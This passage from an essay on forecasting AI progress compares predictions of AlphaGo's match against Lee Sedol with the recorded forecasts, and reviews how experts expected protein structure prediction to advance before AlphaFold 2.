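Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability from the policy network and *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move. If the network gives one move 40 percent and another 10 percent, the first starts with a bonus four times as large. After seven visits, its bonus is proportional to 0.4/8, or 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the untried move, so the search tries the second move unless the first has been doing well. The search therefore spends little time on moves the network rates as unlikely, but it can still try any of them later.

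On reaching a new position, the search evaluates it twice, once with the value network (*v*) and once with a quick rollout to the end of the game (*z*), and takes the average:

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The search adds *V* to the record of every move on the path, and when time runs out AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. The search uses the policy network that imitates humans, although the self-play version is the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suppose this works better because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to settle on one.

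The single-machine program rated 2,177 with the value network and no rollouts, already above every rival. Averaging in the rollout results raised its rating to 2,890.

| Program, as rated in the AlphaGo paper | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |
| Fuego | 1,148 |
| GNU Go | 431 |

On one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four free stones, the handicap at which the best of these programs had been beating professionals, it won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone and 86 percent against Zen. The version that ran on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, was rated about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone. That gap is a little over five dan, or seven years of progress at the average rate of 0.75 dan a year for public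 programs since 2008.

### The match behind closed doors

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan and three-time European champion. They played two games a day, one formal and one informal with much less thinking time. Fan Hui chose the time limits, an impartial referee oversaw the games, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by two and a half points and the rest by resignation. It won the informal games 3–2, but DeepMind's later publicity emphasized the 5–0 result.

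Hassabis nearly gave the news away in an interview. Studio Giochi's *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli* (2015) is dated 21 October, twelve days after the last game. De Toffoli, an Italian games expert and an old friend, remarked that there might be a surprise about Go. Hassabis agreed and said there would be "quite a big surprise" in a few months.

The remark reached the Go world a month later. On 20 November the technology site Re/code ran a story whose headline said that machines can't beat Go, but that Google's AI "whiz" had hinted that his would. The British Go Association's *Go is the Game Machines Can't Beat* reproduces the headline. The American Go E-Journal's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015) reported the story four days later. It credits the interview to the Royal Society and has Hassabis add that he could not talk about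 it yet, words that are missing from the transcript. The question and the rest of the answer are so similar in the two versions that both probably come from the same conversation. If so, Hassabis made the remark in October about a match that DeepMind had already won, and readers in November took it for a hint about work in progress.

### From October to March

The October program was probably not good enough to beat Lee Sedol. It was rated 3,140, about 360 points below the roughly 3,500 that Brundage gives for Lee. Silver recalls on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was difficult to decide whether and when to challenge a world champion, and that the team had to estimate from how fast it was progressing when the program would pass the best human.

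DeepMind was well placed to measure that speed because it could test each new version of AlphaGo against the last. In a lecture at Oxford two weeks before the Seoul match, Hassabis (2016) said that the company had a whole team working on benchmarks, because a distant goal makes it more important to check along the way that the work is heading in the right direction. Outsiders had no published AlphaGo results to extrapolate from before 27 January 2016.

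AlphaGo improved very quickly between its October match against Fan Hui, which it won, and its March match against Lee. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* later rated the two versions on one scale, at 3,144 and 3,739. The gap of 595 points means that the March version should beat the October one about 97 times in 100. It amounts to 2.6 dan in five months, which would have taken public programs about three and a half years at their average pace. Some of the gain came from hardware, since the March version ran on Google's own chips for neural networks. The gap may also overstate the improvement against people, because programs that descend from one another share blind spots, and a new version can learn to beat an old one without improving as much against other opponents.

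### What the team did not know

The developers knew how much better AlphaGo was than other programs, but much less about how it compared with human players. Silver and colleagues anchored their scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 and added his ten games against AlphaGo to their tournament. AlphaGo had won eight. On those games alone, its true chance of beating him could have been anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so it could have been anything from slightly weaker than Fan Hui to 600 Elo points stronger. DeepMind could not have told from this result how AlphaGo would fare against a player rated several hundred points above him.

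When Huang announced the Fan Hui result to other Go programmers on 27 January 2016, he presented the coming match with Lee as a test of whether a program had overtaken the best human players (quoted in Persson, 2016). Silver said his colleagues disagreed widely about how many games AlphaGo would win.

The team also knew that AlphaGo had a fault. In about one game in five, Silver says, it misread part of the position and kept misreading it for tens of moves, which the team called a delusion. AlphaGo could lose when this happened, but otherwise it seemed to play far better than any human. The team knew roughly how often delusions occurred but could not reliably spot one during a game. In the last game in Seoul, they were convinced that AlphaGo was deluded again because it kept predicting a win in a position that looked bad to them. They realised only in the final few moves that it had been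 right.

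## Who forecast the Lee Sedol match better, insiders or outsiders?

DeepMind announced its challenge to Lee on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the first game. Unusually, people inside and outside the company were forecasting the same event at about the same time.

### What outsiders expected

The largest group of outsiders to put numbers on the match was the 571 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened there on 2 February and attracted about three times the site's usual number of forecasters. The crowd did not favour AlphaGo in the first week, but did from 9 February. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd forecast was 65 percent. On Metaculus it was 64 percent. Both figures come from someone who looked them up in 2021 to settle an argument described below. The Good Judgment Open page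 now shows 98 percent, but that forecast dates from 12 March, when AlphaGo was already ahead in the match.

People who knew a lot about Go or game-playing programs were more doubtful. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected predictions on the day of the announcement. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose 2000 survey DeepMind had cited for its ten-year claim, said he would bet on Lee Sedol. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy with little experience, and pointed out that Deep Blue had started regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but needed eight more years to beat Kasparov. Still, he thought AlphaGo might be ready within a year or two. Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance. At first she had thought the challengers could have no idea how strong Lee Sedol was, but she changed her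 mind after hearing more about the program.

Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. According to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*, he thought the program had played a few levels below him in the October games and had not had enough time to improve. He was much less sure that he would win a match held a year or two later.

Most amateurs agreed with him. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a poll on the forum Life in 19x19, 80 of 113 voters (71 percent) picked Lee, 23 (20 percent) picked AlphaGo, and 10 thought it too close to call. More than half expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1. The final tally probably overstates how accurate the voters were. When the match ended, one member congratulated the seven people who had correctly predicted 4–1 to AlphaGo. That option now has 12 votes, so at least five people seem to have voted after they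 knew the result. Without those five votes, Lee's share rises to 74 percent and AlphaGo's falls to 17 percent.

The poll can't have a Brier score, because a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who gives Lee a 55 percent chance votes for him, and so does someone who is certain he will win. Suppose 71 of 100 voters give Lee a 55 percent chance and the other 29 give him 20 percent. Lee wins the vote, but the average forecast gives him only 45 percent, which makes AlphaGo the favourite. The poll also asked for the match score, but a person can predict 4–1 with a lot of confidence or very little.

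### What the insiders said

David Silver told Scientific American in January that the team would be "very disappointed if we lose", but that humans had tricks the team could not train AlphaGo against. Hassabis avoided predicting a winner in his lecture at the University of Oxford on 24 February. He said that Lee was at least 600 Elo points stronger than Fan Hui and should beat him about 97 percent of the time, so AlphaGo had to play much better than it had in October. The team had a running estimate of the program's strength, but Hassabis said the current figure was confidential until the match.

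He also admitted that the team had underestimated AlphaGo before. In October the team had hoped to win at least one game against Fan Hui, and AlphaGo's 5–0 win was "very surprising to us".

The only number from Hassabis comes from an interview with The Verge the morning after the first game. He told Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that the team had been telling people the match was 50-50, and that this was "still probably right". It is hard to take both statements literally, because if each game had been an even contest, winning the first would have raised AlphaGo's chance of winning the match to 11 in 16, or 69 percent. Hassabis may have been polite to an opponent he was about to face again, or he may not have recalculated the odds.

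In private, the team members disagreed. Silver recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that just before the match, everyone held up one finger for each game they thought AlphaGo would win, and there was "an amazing spread". He predicted 4–1, which was the actual score. He told this story four years later, so he may be misremembering his forecast, but he also gave a reason for it. The team had found that AlphaGo suffered one of the delusions described earlier in about one game in five, and it was likely to lose those games.

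That reasoning can be turned into a probability. Suppose AlphaGo loses every game in which it has a delusion and wins all the others, and that delusions strike independently. Its chance of winning any game is then 0.8, and its chance of winning at least three of five is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

The middle term, 41 percent, is the chance of exactly 4–1. Silver therefore picked the most likely score, but on his own assumptions it still had less than an even chance of being right.

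His colleagues had good reason to hesitate. The team had measured the fault in earlier games, but nobody knew whether a player of Lee's strength could trigger it more often. If he could trigger it in two games out of five, AlphaGo's chance of winning the match would fall from 94 percent to 68 percent. Silver says that in the one game AlphaGo lost, Lee played a sequence the program had not predicted, and a delusion followed. After the match, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that the result had come "to everyone's surprise, including ours". That may be an exaggeration, but the range of forecasts the team gave by holding up fingers also suggests that they were not sure of winning.

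### Scoring the forecasts

AlphaGo won, so the outcome counts as 1. On the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the two crowd forecasts score

$$(0.65 - 1)^2 = 0.1225 \qquad (0.64 - 1)^2 = 0.1296$$

The table lists them with the other forecasts that can be expressed as a probability. The figure in the last row is implied by the fault rate; Silver did not state it as a forecast.

| Forecast | When | Chance given to AlphaGo | Brier score |
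|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd on Good Judgment Open | 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Crowd on Metaculus | Before the match | 64% | 0.13 |
| Hajin Lee | 27 January | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hassabis, as he reported it | Before the match | 50% | 0.25 |
| Implied by Silver's one game in five | Before the match | 94% | 0.003 |

On Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, the crowds score 0.245 and 0.259. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, someone who makes many predictions with 80 percent confidence, and is right 80 percent of the time, scores 0.32 on that scale, which was roughly average in the project's forecasting tournament. But the comparison favors the crowds, because they are scored on one match that went the way they expected, while an average over many questions includes some that go the other way. Had AlphaGo lost, the 65 percent forecast would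 have scored 0.845. A forecaster who says 65 percent and is right exactly that often averages 0.455.

Outsiders who gave AlphaGo a modest edge therefore forecast the match better than Hassabis did with the only number he gave in public. Only Silver's reasoning shows an advantage for insiders, and he did not publish that reasoning before the match.

### Judging the wrong version

The experts who picked Lee mostly judged AlphaGo by its October games against Fan Hui, the only ones they had. In early February, the Go programmer Kierulf (2016), in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, used professional players' reviews of those games to consider Lee's chances. A voter in the *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* thread thought five months of training might close the gap but still chose a 4–1 win for Lee "based on what we've seen so far".

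They judged the October program well. It was rated about 360 points below Lee, so it had an 11 percent chance of winning a single game and about a 1 percent chance of winning three out of five. The program that came to Seoul was about 600 points stronger. If Lee's rating was about 3,500, this version should have won about 80 percent of games and 94 percent of matches. Silver's fault rate implies the same figures, although the agreement is partly luck because the ratings are approximate. The program went from very unlikely to win to strong favourite almost entirely because of five months of work that outsiders could not see.

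Outsiders could have guessed how much AlphaGo would improve before the match, and one of them nearly did. The 4 dan player from Cambridge who had posted DeepMind's first Go paper on the forum a year earlier noticed that AlphaGo had apparently been about 3 dan in February 2015 and perhaps 8 dan, on the European scale, by October. He wondered how strong it would be by March, but he expected diminishing returns. Before the match he thought Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1, though with "a big uncertainty". By his own figures, AlphaGo had gained five dan in eight months. At that pace it would gain about three more in the next five months, and it needed only about one and a half to draw level with Lee, so even half the pace would have been enough.

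This was a rough calculation from a second-hand report and a guess about amateur grades. It might well have been wrong, since programs had hit plateaus before. But it used evidence of how fast AlphaGo was improving, while even an expert review of the October games could only show how strong it had been in October.

### Did superforecasters give AlphaGo 20 percent?

In 2021 the match served as evidence in a debate between two AI safety researchers about whether AI progress can be predicted at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps in ability, while Paul Christiano expects measured trends to be a fairly good guide. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, the people whom the Good Judgment Project identified as its most accurate forecasters, had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee. He said he had not disagreed at the time, though he grew nervous as the match approached and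 suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on it.

A commenter checked the record, found the figures of 65 and 64 percent, and called the statement false. The commenter argued that if the forecasters had been right about AlphaGo and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust forecasters a little more and Yudkowsky a little less. The commenter also mentioned the earlier Metaculus question about whether a program would beat any professional in 2016, where the forecast had jumped on the news of Fan Hui's defeat. Someone replied, wondering whether Yudkowsky had remembered the 20 percent from that question. In another reply, someone argued that the jump showed enough surprise to support Yudkowsky's argument, whichever match he had in mind.

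Yudkowsky stood by his memory, partly because he had bet his own money on the match and advised others to do the same. He pointed out that anyone could forecast on the two sites, whereas he had been talking about superforecasters. He linked to one example but said he might be wrong to remember reading it at the time.

On Good Judgment Open, a superforecaster gave AlphaGo a 10 percent chance of winning, then lowered it to 5 percent. He reasoned that Fan Hui had won two of his ten games against AlphaGo but would be lucky to win one in ten against Lee. He also relied on the professional Go player Myungwan Kim, who thought that AlphaGo timed its moves poorly and would stop improving if it played mostly against itself. Chess programs had taken nine years to get from beating an international master to beating Kasparov, so getting from Fan Hui to Lee in five months seemed "really ambitious".

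Another user suggested that the superforecaster could judge the strength of the version he couldn't see from DeepMind's decisions. DeepMind had chosen the date and put up a million dollars, and the user asked why it hadn't waited until April or May if it thought its chances were only 5 percent. The superforecaster answered that he did not want to read too much into the team's actions. The argument was far from conclusive, since the publicity might have been worth the prize money even at poor odds, but it was a good reason to go above 5 percent.

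A second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo an 8 percent chance. Asked whether he would bet on that forecast, he said that the site was technically a game and that part of his 8 percent was "playing the game". The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report their true estimates only if they want the best expected score. Someone who wants to top the leaderboard may do better with an extreme forecast that sets him apart from the crowd.

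These two forecasts score 0.90 and 0.85, far worse than a coin toss. They make Yudkowsky's memory believable, but two people, one of whom he picked as an illustration, are too few to show what superforecasters as a group thought, and nobody in the exchange gave an average for the group. On the evidence available, some of the best-regarded forecasters were badly wrong, while the crowd that included them gave the actual outcome a better than even chance.

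### How much one match can show

AlphaGo's victory counts heavily against the lowest forecasts, because a forecast of 65 percent gave it 13 times the probability that a forecast of 5 percent did. But the crowd's 65 percent was only 1.3 times Hassabis's 50 percent, and Silver's implied 94 percent was only about 1.4 times the crowd's figure. Ratios that small are almost worthless as evidence of skill. If the true chance was always 65 percent, it would take about 65 such matches, on average, for the results to favour the crowd's forecast over a 50-50 forecast by 20 to one.

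The forecasts also came at different times. Schaeffer and Hajin Lee gave theirs on the day of the announcement, while the crowds could revise theirs until the eve of the match. The match cannot show whether insiders are better forecasters in general, because the insiders who gave their views had different information from everyone else. To separate skill from access to information, someone would have had to show both groups AlphaGo's current rating.

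After AlphaGo had won the first two games, 73 people answered the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and gave Lee a 25 percent chance of winning at least one. If AlphaGo had a delusion in one game out of five and lost each of those games, Lee's chance was 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, and still 36 percent for anyone who answered after the third game. Outsiders who had seen only two AlphaGo victories could not have known about the delusions. Lee won the fourth game on 13 March.

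## What did structural biologists expect of protein structure prediction?

Anyone forecasting progress in protein structure prediction had better data than people forecasting progress in Go. They could extrapolate from CASP's results, though for many years the trend was discouraging.

In Saplakoglu's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024), John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP, describes the early entries as "random". David Baker's program Rosetta, which modelled the interactions between atoms, took a clear lead in 1998, but Baker says its predictions were not accurate enough to be useful.

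CASP's organisers sort their test proteins by difficulty. In template-based modelling, experimenters have already solved the structure of a related protein, and predictors can adapt it. Free modelling is harder because predictors have no such structure to adapt. CASP's record of progress dates the first reasonably accurate free model to the 2000 round, but later gains came mainly on small proteins of up to 120 amino acids.

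In AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), the free-modelling curve is basically flat for about ten years before the 2012 round. Template-based models also improved slowly in the decade before 2014, then gained more accuracy between 2014 and 2016 than in that decade. Crow writes in a magazine feature, *Go with the fold*, that the researchers behind CASP were close to abandoning it until 2014. Extrapolating from the flat years would have given no date for a solution, just as the Go plateau after 2012 gave none.

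### How mutations show which parts touch

Progress resumed when researchers learned to infer a protein's shape from the sequences of its relatives. A doctoral student who attended the 2020 conference gives an example in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*. A negatively charged amino acid can sit next to a positively charged one in the folded protein, even if the two are far apart along the chain. Their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes the first positive, the protein may no longer fold properly unless another mutation makes the second negative. Amino acids that touch therefore tend to change in pairs as proteins evolve.

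To find the pairs, researchers line up the sequences of hundreds or thousands of related proteins and look for positions that change together. They usually count two amino acids within 8 ångströms of each other as touching. A program then searches for a shape that fits all the predicted contacts.

The idea dates back to the 1990s, but the early statistics were too simple, because correlations spread from one pair to the next. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, even if they are nowhere near each other. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 for each touching pair. If A and C are linked only through B, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which looks like good evidence of a contact. The remedy is to ask how strongly A and C are related once B has been accounted for, which statisticians call the partial correlation:

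$$r_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64}{0.36} = 0$$

This correction removes the false contact. In the early 2010s several groups applied such corrections to all positions in a protein at once. Moult later learned that statisticians had known about the error for decades, and told Saplakoglu that in hindsight one wonders, "How could I be so stupid?"

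In the 2014 round, 27 percent of the contacts predicted by the best method were correct, compared with 47 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in 2018. At first, contact prediction did little to raise overall scores, because it needs many related sequences and most of the free-modelling proteins in 2014 had few. Even so, Baker's group produced two models that year so accurate that one assessor thought Baker might have solved the problem.

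Some of the later gains came from deep neural networks. In 2016, Jinbo Xu of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago published a method that treats the table of paired mutations as an image, with one pixel for each pair of amino acids, and trains an image-recognition network to pick out the true contacts. Contacts form patterns, so a network that processes the whole table can use the surrounding entries to correct a doubtful one. AlQuraishi later called the method the first real impact of deep learning on structure prediction.

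### The first AlphaFold

A few weeks before the results of the 2018 round came out, Xu released another paper, in which his network predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids, not just whether they touched. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, some predictors were saying that Xu would win. DeepMind, which had never entered before, came first in free modelling.

The first AlphaFold also predicted distances, and DeepMind seems to have had the idea independently. Xu's program kept only the most likely distance for each pair. AlphaFold kept the whole range of possibilities with a probability for each, and turned them into a score for any proposed shape. Leaving out some details, the score was

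$$E = -\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{P_{ij}(d_{ij})}{P^{\text{ref}}_{ij}(d_{ij})}$$

Here *d* is the distance between amino acids *i* and *j* in the proposed shape, *P* is the probability the network gives to that distance, and *P*^ref is the probability for an ordinary pair equally far apart along the chain. A lower score is better. If the network gives a distance a 60 percent chance and an ordinary pair would have 5 percent, that distance adds −log 12, or about −2.5, to the shape's score. If the network gives it only 1 percent, it adds about 1.6.

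DeepMind added a conventional physics-based term, and the program then adjusted the chain little by little to lower the total. The team had started with more elaborate ways of assembling the chain and found only halfway through the 2018 round that this simpler method was enough.

AlQuraishi, who had entered a program of his own, compared the result with the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had improved by almost exactly the average, and AlphaFold by about 1.8 times the average. He advised readers to take the comparison with "a mountainful of salt", because it rested on only a few rounds and the proteins vary in difficulty.

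Caution is also warranted because, by his account, the 2014 round had gained little, so nearly all of the progress in his average came in 2016. He judged the 2016 advance to be about as large as DeepMind's. The first AlphaFold therefore advanced at nearly twice the average pace, but its gain was about the same size as the previous round's. On CASP's figures, the average for the best free models rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018.

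The result upset predictors more than one would expect from those numbers. At least one researcher at the conference asked AlQuraishi "What just happened?", and AlQuraishi thought most of the academics he spoke to felt the same. Many had feared that a team of about ten had outsmarted them with a brilliant insight. They were relieved to find that the team's ideas were close to their own, and some then attributed the win to Google's resources. Xu also thought DeepMind's approach was broadly similar to those of other teams using AI.

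AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's advantage to simple ideas that anyone could copy, and wrote that if he was right, academic groups should improve substantially before long. By 2020, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report, other groups had overtaken the 2018 version of AlphaFold, and automatic servers, some open to the public, roughly matched the best results from 2018.

### What AlQuraishi wrote in 2018, and what he remembered in 2020

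His forecast for the whole field is the best documented of any made before AlphaFold 2. The 2018 post contains one part of it, and the rest comes from *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, which he wrote after he knew the result.

| Expectation | In writing since | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mean GDT_TS of about 85 in free modelling by 2022, if the trend held | December 2018 | AlphaFold 2 scored about 85 on the hardest proteins in 2020 |
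| Median error of 4 ångströms by 2022 | December 2020 | 1.6 ångströms in 2020 |
| Scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s | December 2020 | About two-thirds of proteins in 2020 |
| Median GDT_TS of about 80 in 2020, on hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved | December 2020 | 92.4 |

AlQuraishi heavily hedged his forecast of when the problem would be solved. He wrote that if the trend, including AlphaFold's contribution, continued, "perhaps" in four years people could call the problem solved as far as overall shape was concerned. He added that there was no real reason to believe it would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. He also suspected that people had left the conference a little too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. Elsewhere in the post he called something like a solution conceivable within about five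 years.

AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast was also better than a comparison with the 2020 median of 92.4 suggests. That median covers all the proteins in the 2020 round, including those with close relatives whose structures could be copied, while his forecast concerned free modelling. The trend line that Kryshtafovych and colleagues drew for 2020 falls from about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest. The level AlQuraishi forecast for free modelling was therefore almost exactly right, but it was reached two years earlier than he expected. A straight line from CASP's average of 65.7 in 2018 to his forecast of 85 in 2022 gives about 75 for 2020, which is about ten points too low.

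He later described his forecast as a median somewhere between 70 and 90, which is less precise than the mean of 85 he had published, even though he could consult his own post.

If he remembers his expectation about fine detail correctly, he was off by much more, perhaps seven to nine years. He adds that he might even have called such accuracy impossible without simulating the physics of the molecule. Nobody can check the date he remembers, but his 2018 post shows a similar attitude. It said that the field was much further from a solution on a stricter version of the score. He also could not tell whether there had been any detectable progress toward the accuracy needed for drug design, which can be about 1 ångström where the drug binds.

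### Right about the field, wrong about one laboratory

AlQuraishi noticed that his forecast of 4 ångströms would have been about right for the next best group after AlphaFold, out of about 97 in the 2020 round. Moult described a similar gap in *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, a *Nature* news story reprinted in *Scientific American*. He said that on moderately difficult proteins, the best of the other teams typically scored 75, while AlphaFold scored about 90.

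Baker's group was the runner-up. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group post compares models of one coronavirus protein from Baker's group, Zhang's group and AlphaFold 2. Both groups got the core of the protein wrong, while AlphaFold 2 reproduced it closely. On an easier protein, all three found the right fold, but only AlphaFold 2 captured a kink in one of the spirals.

AlQuraishi's success in forecasting the rest of the field needs two qualifications. His trend included the first AlphaFold, so he was forecasting the best result from anyone, not the progress of DeepMind's rivals. And Baker's and Zhang's groups both built on ideas that DeepMind had presented in 2018, so without DeepMind the runners-up of 2020 would probably have scored lower. As it was, they were if anything ahead of his forecast, which was 4 ångströms in 2022.

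A few days before he learned the number, he guessed that it would be about 80. This was too low, even though he assumed that DeepMind had repeated its 2018 performance and done in two years what he thought would take four. Another step as large as the last would have raised CASP's free-modelling average from 65.7 to 78.5, close to his guess.

### What other people expected

No one else's expectations are so well recorded, but the design of CASP reflects those of its organisers. In 2008 they added a refinement category, in which predictors start from a decent model and try to improve it. They assumed that methods based on patterns in data would not reach atomic accuracy without some representation of the physics. AlQuraishi's colleagues took a similar view when he released a purely learned model in 2018. He says in McDonough's *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* (2024) that they found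 it "kind of cute" but thought physics would be needed in the end. In 2020 no refined model came close to AlphaFold 2's direct predictions, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the 2008 assumption was apparently wrong.

Researchers' choices of what to work on also indicate what they expected. The doctoral student from Oxford had picked structure prediction as a research topic, believing that a solution would take many laboratories several more years. Within days of the announcement, the student wrote that a new topic might now be necessary. AlQuraishi had also planned his research years ahead around the problem. These choices are more convincing than a remark to a journalist because the researchers stood to lose something if they were wrong, but they don't show whether the researchers expected to wait five years or 20.

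Ramakrishnan said in DeepMind's announcement that the result came decades early. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist and former CASP assessor, lends this some support, since she told the reporter that she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. Both spoke after the event. None of AlQuraishi's forecasts, whether recorded at the time or recalled later, put this problem decades away, although in 2018 he thought that predicting a structure from one sequence, without related sequences, might be 20 years away. Crow's feature, which describes the problem as still unsolved, reports that some researchers expected a solution "pretty soon". The specialists who followed CASP most closely may have expected it sooner than biologists in general, but there are too few accounts here to establish that.

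The assessors' behaviour in 2020 is better evidence of surprise than most of the quotations. Early that summer, one of them sent Moult an impressive model from the anonymous group 427. Moult thought it was a one-off until several more arrived. Andrei Lupas, another assessor, guessed that the group was DeepMind, as did most of his colleagues. The organisers worried that the group might be cheating. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data for a protein but had failed for ten years to work out its structure, so nobody could have looked up the answer. With the group's model, he had the structure in half an hour. In a later article, Lupas and fellow assessors called the result an "astonishing breakthrough".

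Crowd forecasts reveal little about what people expected before AlphaFold 2. Metaculus has a question on whether a breakthrough in protein structure prediction will come before 2031, but its probability of 99 percent reflects AlphaFold 2's success. Forecasters overestimated Alphabet's chances on another Metaculus question, *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), which opened a year after that result. The 127 forecasters gave Google's parent company a 90 percent chance of winning the 2022 round, but DeepMind did not enter, and the forecast had a Brier score of 0.81.

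### The argument over "solved"

On 30 November 2020, CASP announced in a press release that researchers had found an AI solution to the challenge. Moult was more careful, telling the press that the problem was solved "in some sense". In their later overview, he and the other organisers limited the claim to the classical problem and to single proteins.

Russ Altman, a bioengineer at Stanford, disputed the claim that protein structure prediction had been solved. In Stanford HAI's *AI Has Sped Up Biological Discovery by Cracking the Mystery of Proteins*, he explained that mathematicians and computer scientists call a problem solved when the method works every time. AlphaFold 2 works most of the time, and the user then has to check whether the answer looks usable. He had no doubts about the size of the advance, and said that the many sceptics who thought AI could never predict structures this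 well had been wrong.

The Oxford student called AlphaFold 2 a general solution but not a universal one. DeepMind had trained it on the public archive of structures, which over-represents proteins that crystallise easily, and it still relied on related sequences, which a newly designed protein does not have. AlQuraishi mentions people on Twitter who asked to hear about AlphaFold 2 again when its error was down to 0.2 ångströms. He replied that many uses in biology need accuracy of only 3 or 4 ångströms. In his informal Twitter poll, about 80 percent of respondents were pretty or very excited by AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and about 10 percent were unimpressed.

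At this level of accuracy, some differences between prediction and experiment could be due to the experiment. One assessor looked at seven proteins where the best models differed from experiment in small regions. He found that 64 of the 105 amino acids in those regions lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them into a shape they would not have in a living cell. In another case, experimenters found a mistake in their own structure after comparing it with AlphaFold 2's. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of these were for proteins measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique often used on floppy molecules, and three were for parts of larger complexes, which the program had to predict without information about the neighbouring parts.

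The threshold for calling the problem solved affects how forecasts are judged, because it changes the date of the solution. Kryshtafovych and colleagues regard the fold as usually correct above a GDT_TS of 50. In 2018 the best models passed 60 even on the hardest proteins, and the organisers write that this already solved the problem, as classically defined, for most proteins. AlQuraishi wrote of the same results that year that the problem was not solved. A forecast made in 2010 that a solution would take ten years could therefore be judged either two years too late or exactly right.

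AlQuraishi defended the word in 2020 by distinguishing scientific problems from engineering problems. In a scientific problem, he wrote, nobody knows whether a path to the answer exists, whereas in an engineering problem experts know which pieces they need, though assembling them may take enormous effort. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned most of what remained into engineering, and predicted that modeling complexes of several proteins would then be easier than modeling single proteins had been. In the next round, in 2022, the best models reproduced the contacts between proteins in a complex almost twice as accurately as the best models had in 2020.

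In *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report that predictors in the 2024 round did not miss a single fold, but they call the prediction of single-domain folds only "nearly solved". They found that predictors still had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular local structure and proteins that change shape when they bind to others.

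## What did the AlphaFold team expect, and when did it know?

DeepMind began working on proteins in 2016. According to Saplakoglu, Demis Hassabis was in Seoul for the match against Lee Sedol when he thought of Foldit, an online game in which people with no training in biology fold protein chains. He wondered whether a program that could learn the intuition of Go masters could also learn that of good Foldit players. Protein folding also met the conditions that *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024) gives for a problem that suits AI: a vast number of possible answers, a clear score to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. But this was his Nobel lecture, given after AlphaGo and AlphaFold had succeeded, so he could have fitted the conditions to them.

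John Jumper, who shared the 2024 chemistry prize with Hassabis and David Baker, joined in October 2017 and later led the work on AlphaFold 2. He told Saplakoglu that he already thought the public archive held enough structures to solve the problem and that only the ideas were missing.

The team was much less sure of itself in 2018. Before entering CASP that year, its members debated whether to compete anonymously to avoid the risk of humiliation. A few months before the results conference, Hassabis asked them, "Are we going to go after solving this or not?" If not, he wanted to look for other problems where they could make a big difference. They decided to continue.

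### Starting again

The first AlphaFold used a network designed for images to predict distances and a separate procedure to fit a shape to them, so errors in the final shape never fed back into the network's training. An end-to-end system uses a single network to predict the coordinates from the sequence, so training can adjust every weight to reduce the error in the finished structure. AlQuraishi had already built such a system, but it was not accurate enough to compete.

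The slides of Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (Jumper, 2024), describe how DeepMind moved to this design. After the first AlphaFold, the team spent some time predicting structures without any related sequences to learn how to build physics into the network. This also forced it to discard its "highly tuned systems". That probably helped, because most new ideas at first perform worse than a system that people have tuned for a long time.

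Around October 2018, the team fed the first AlphaFold's predicted distances into an early version of the new structure-building component. The combination scored about 2 GDT points below the published system. Jumper reasonably took this as a strong sign that the end-to-end approach would work, since a first attempt had come close to a well-tuned system.

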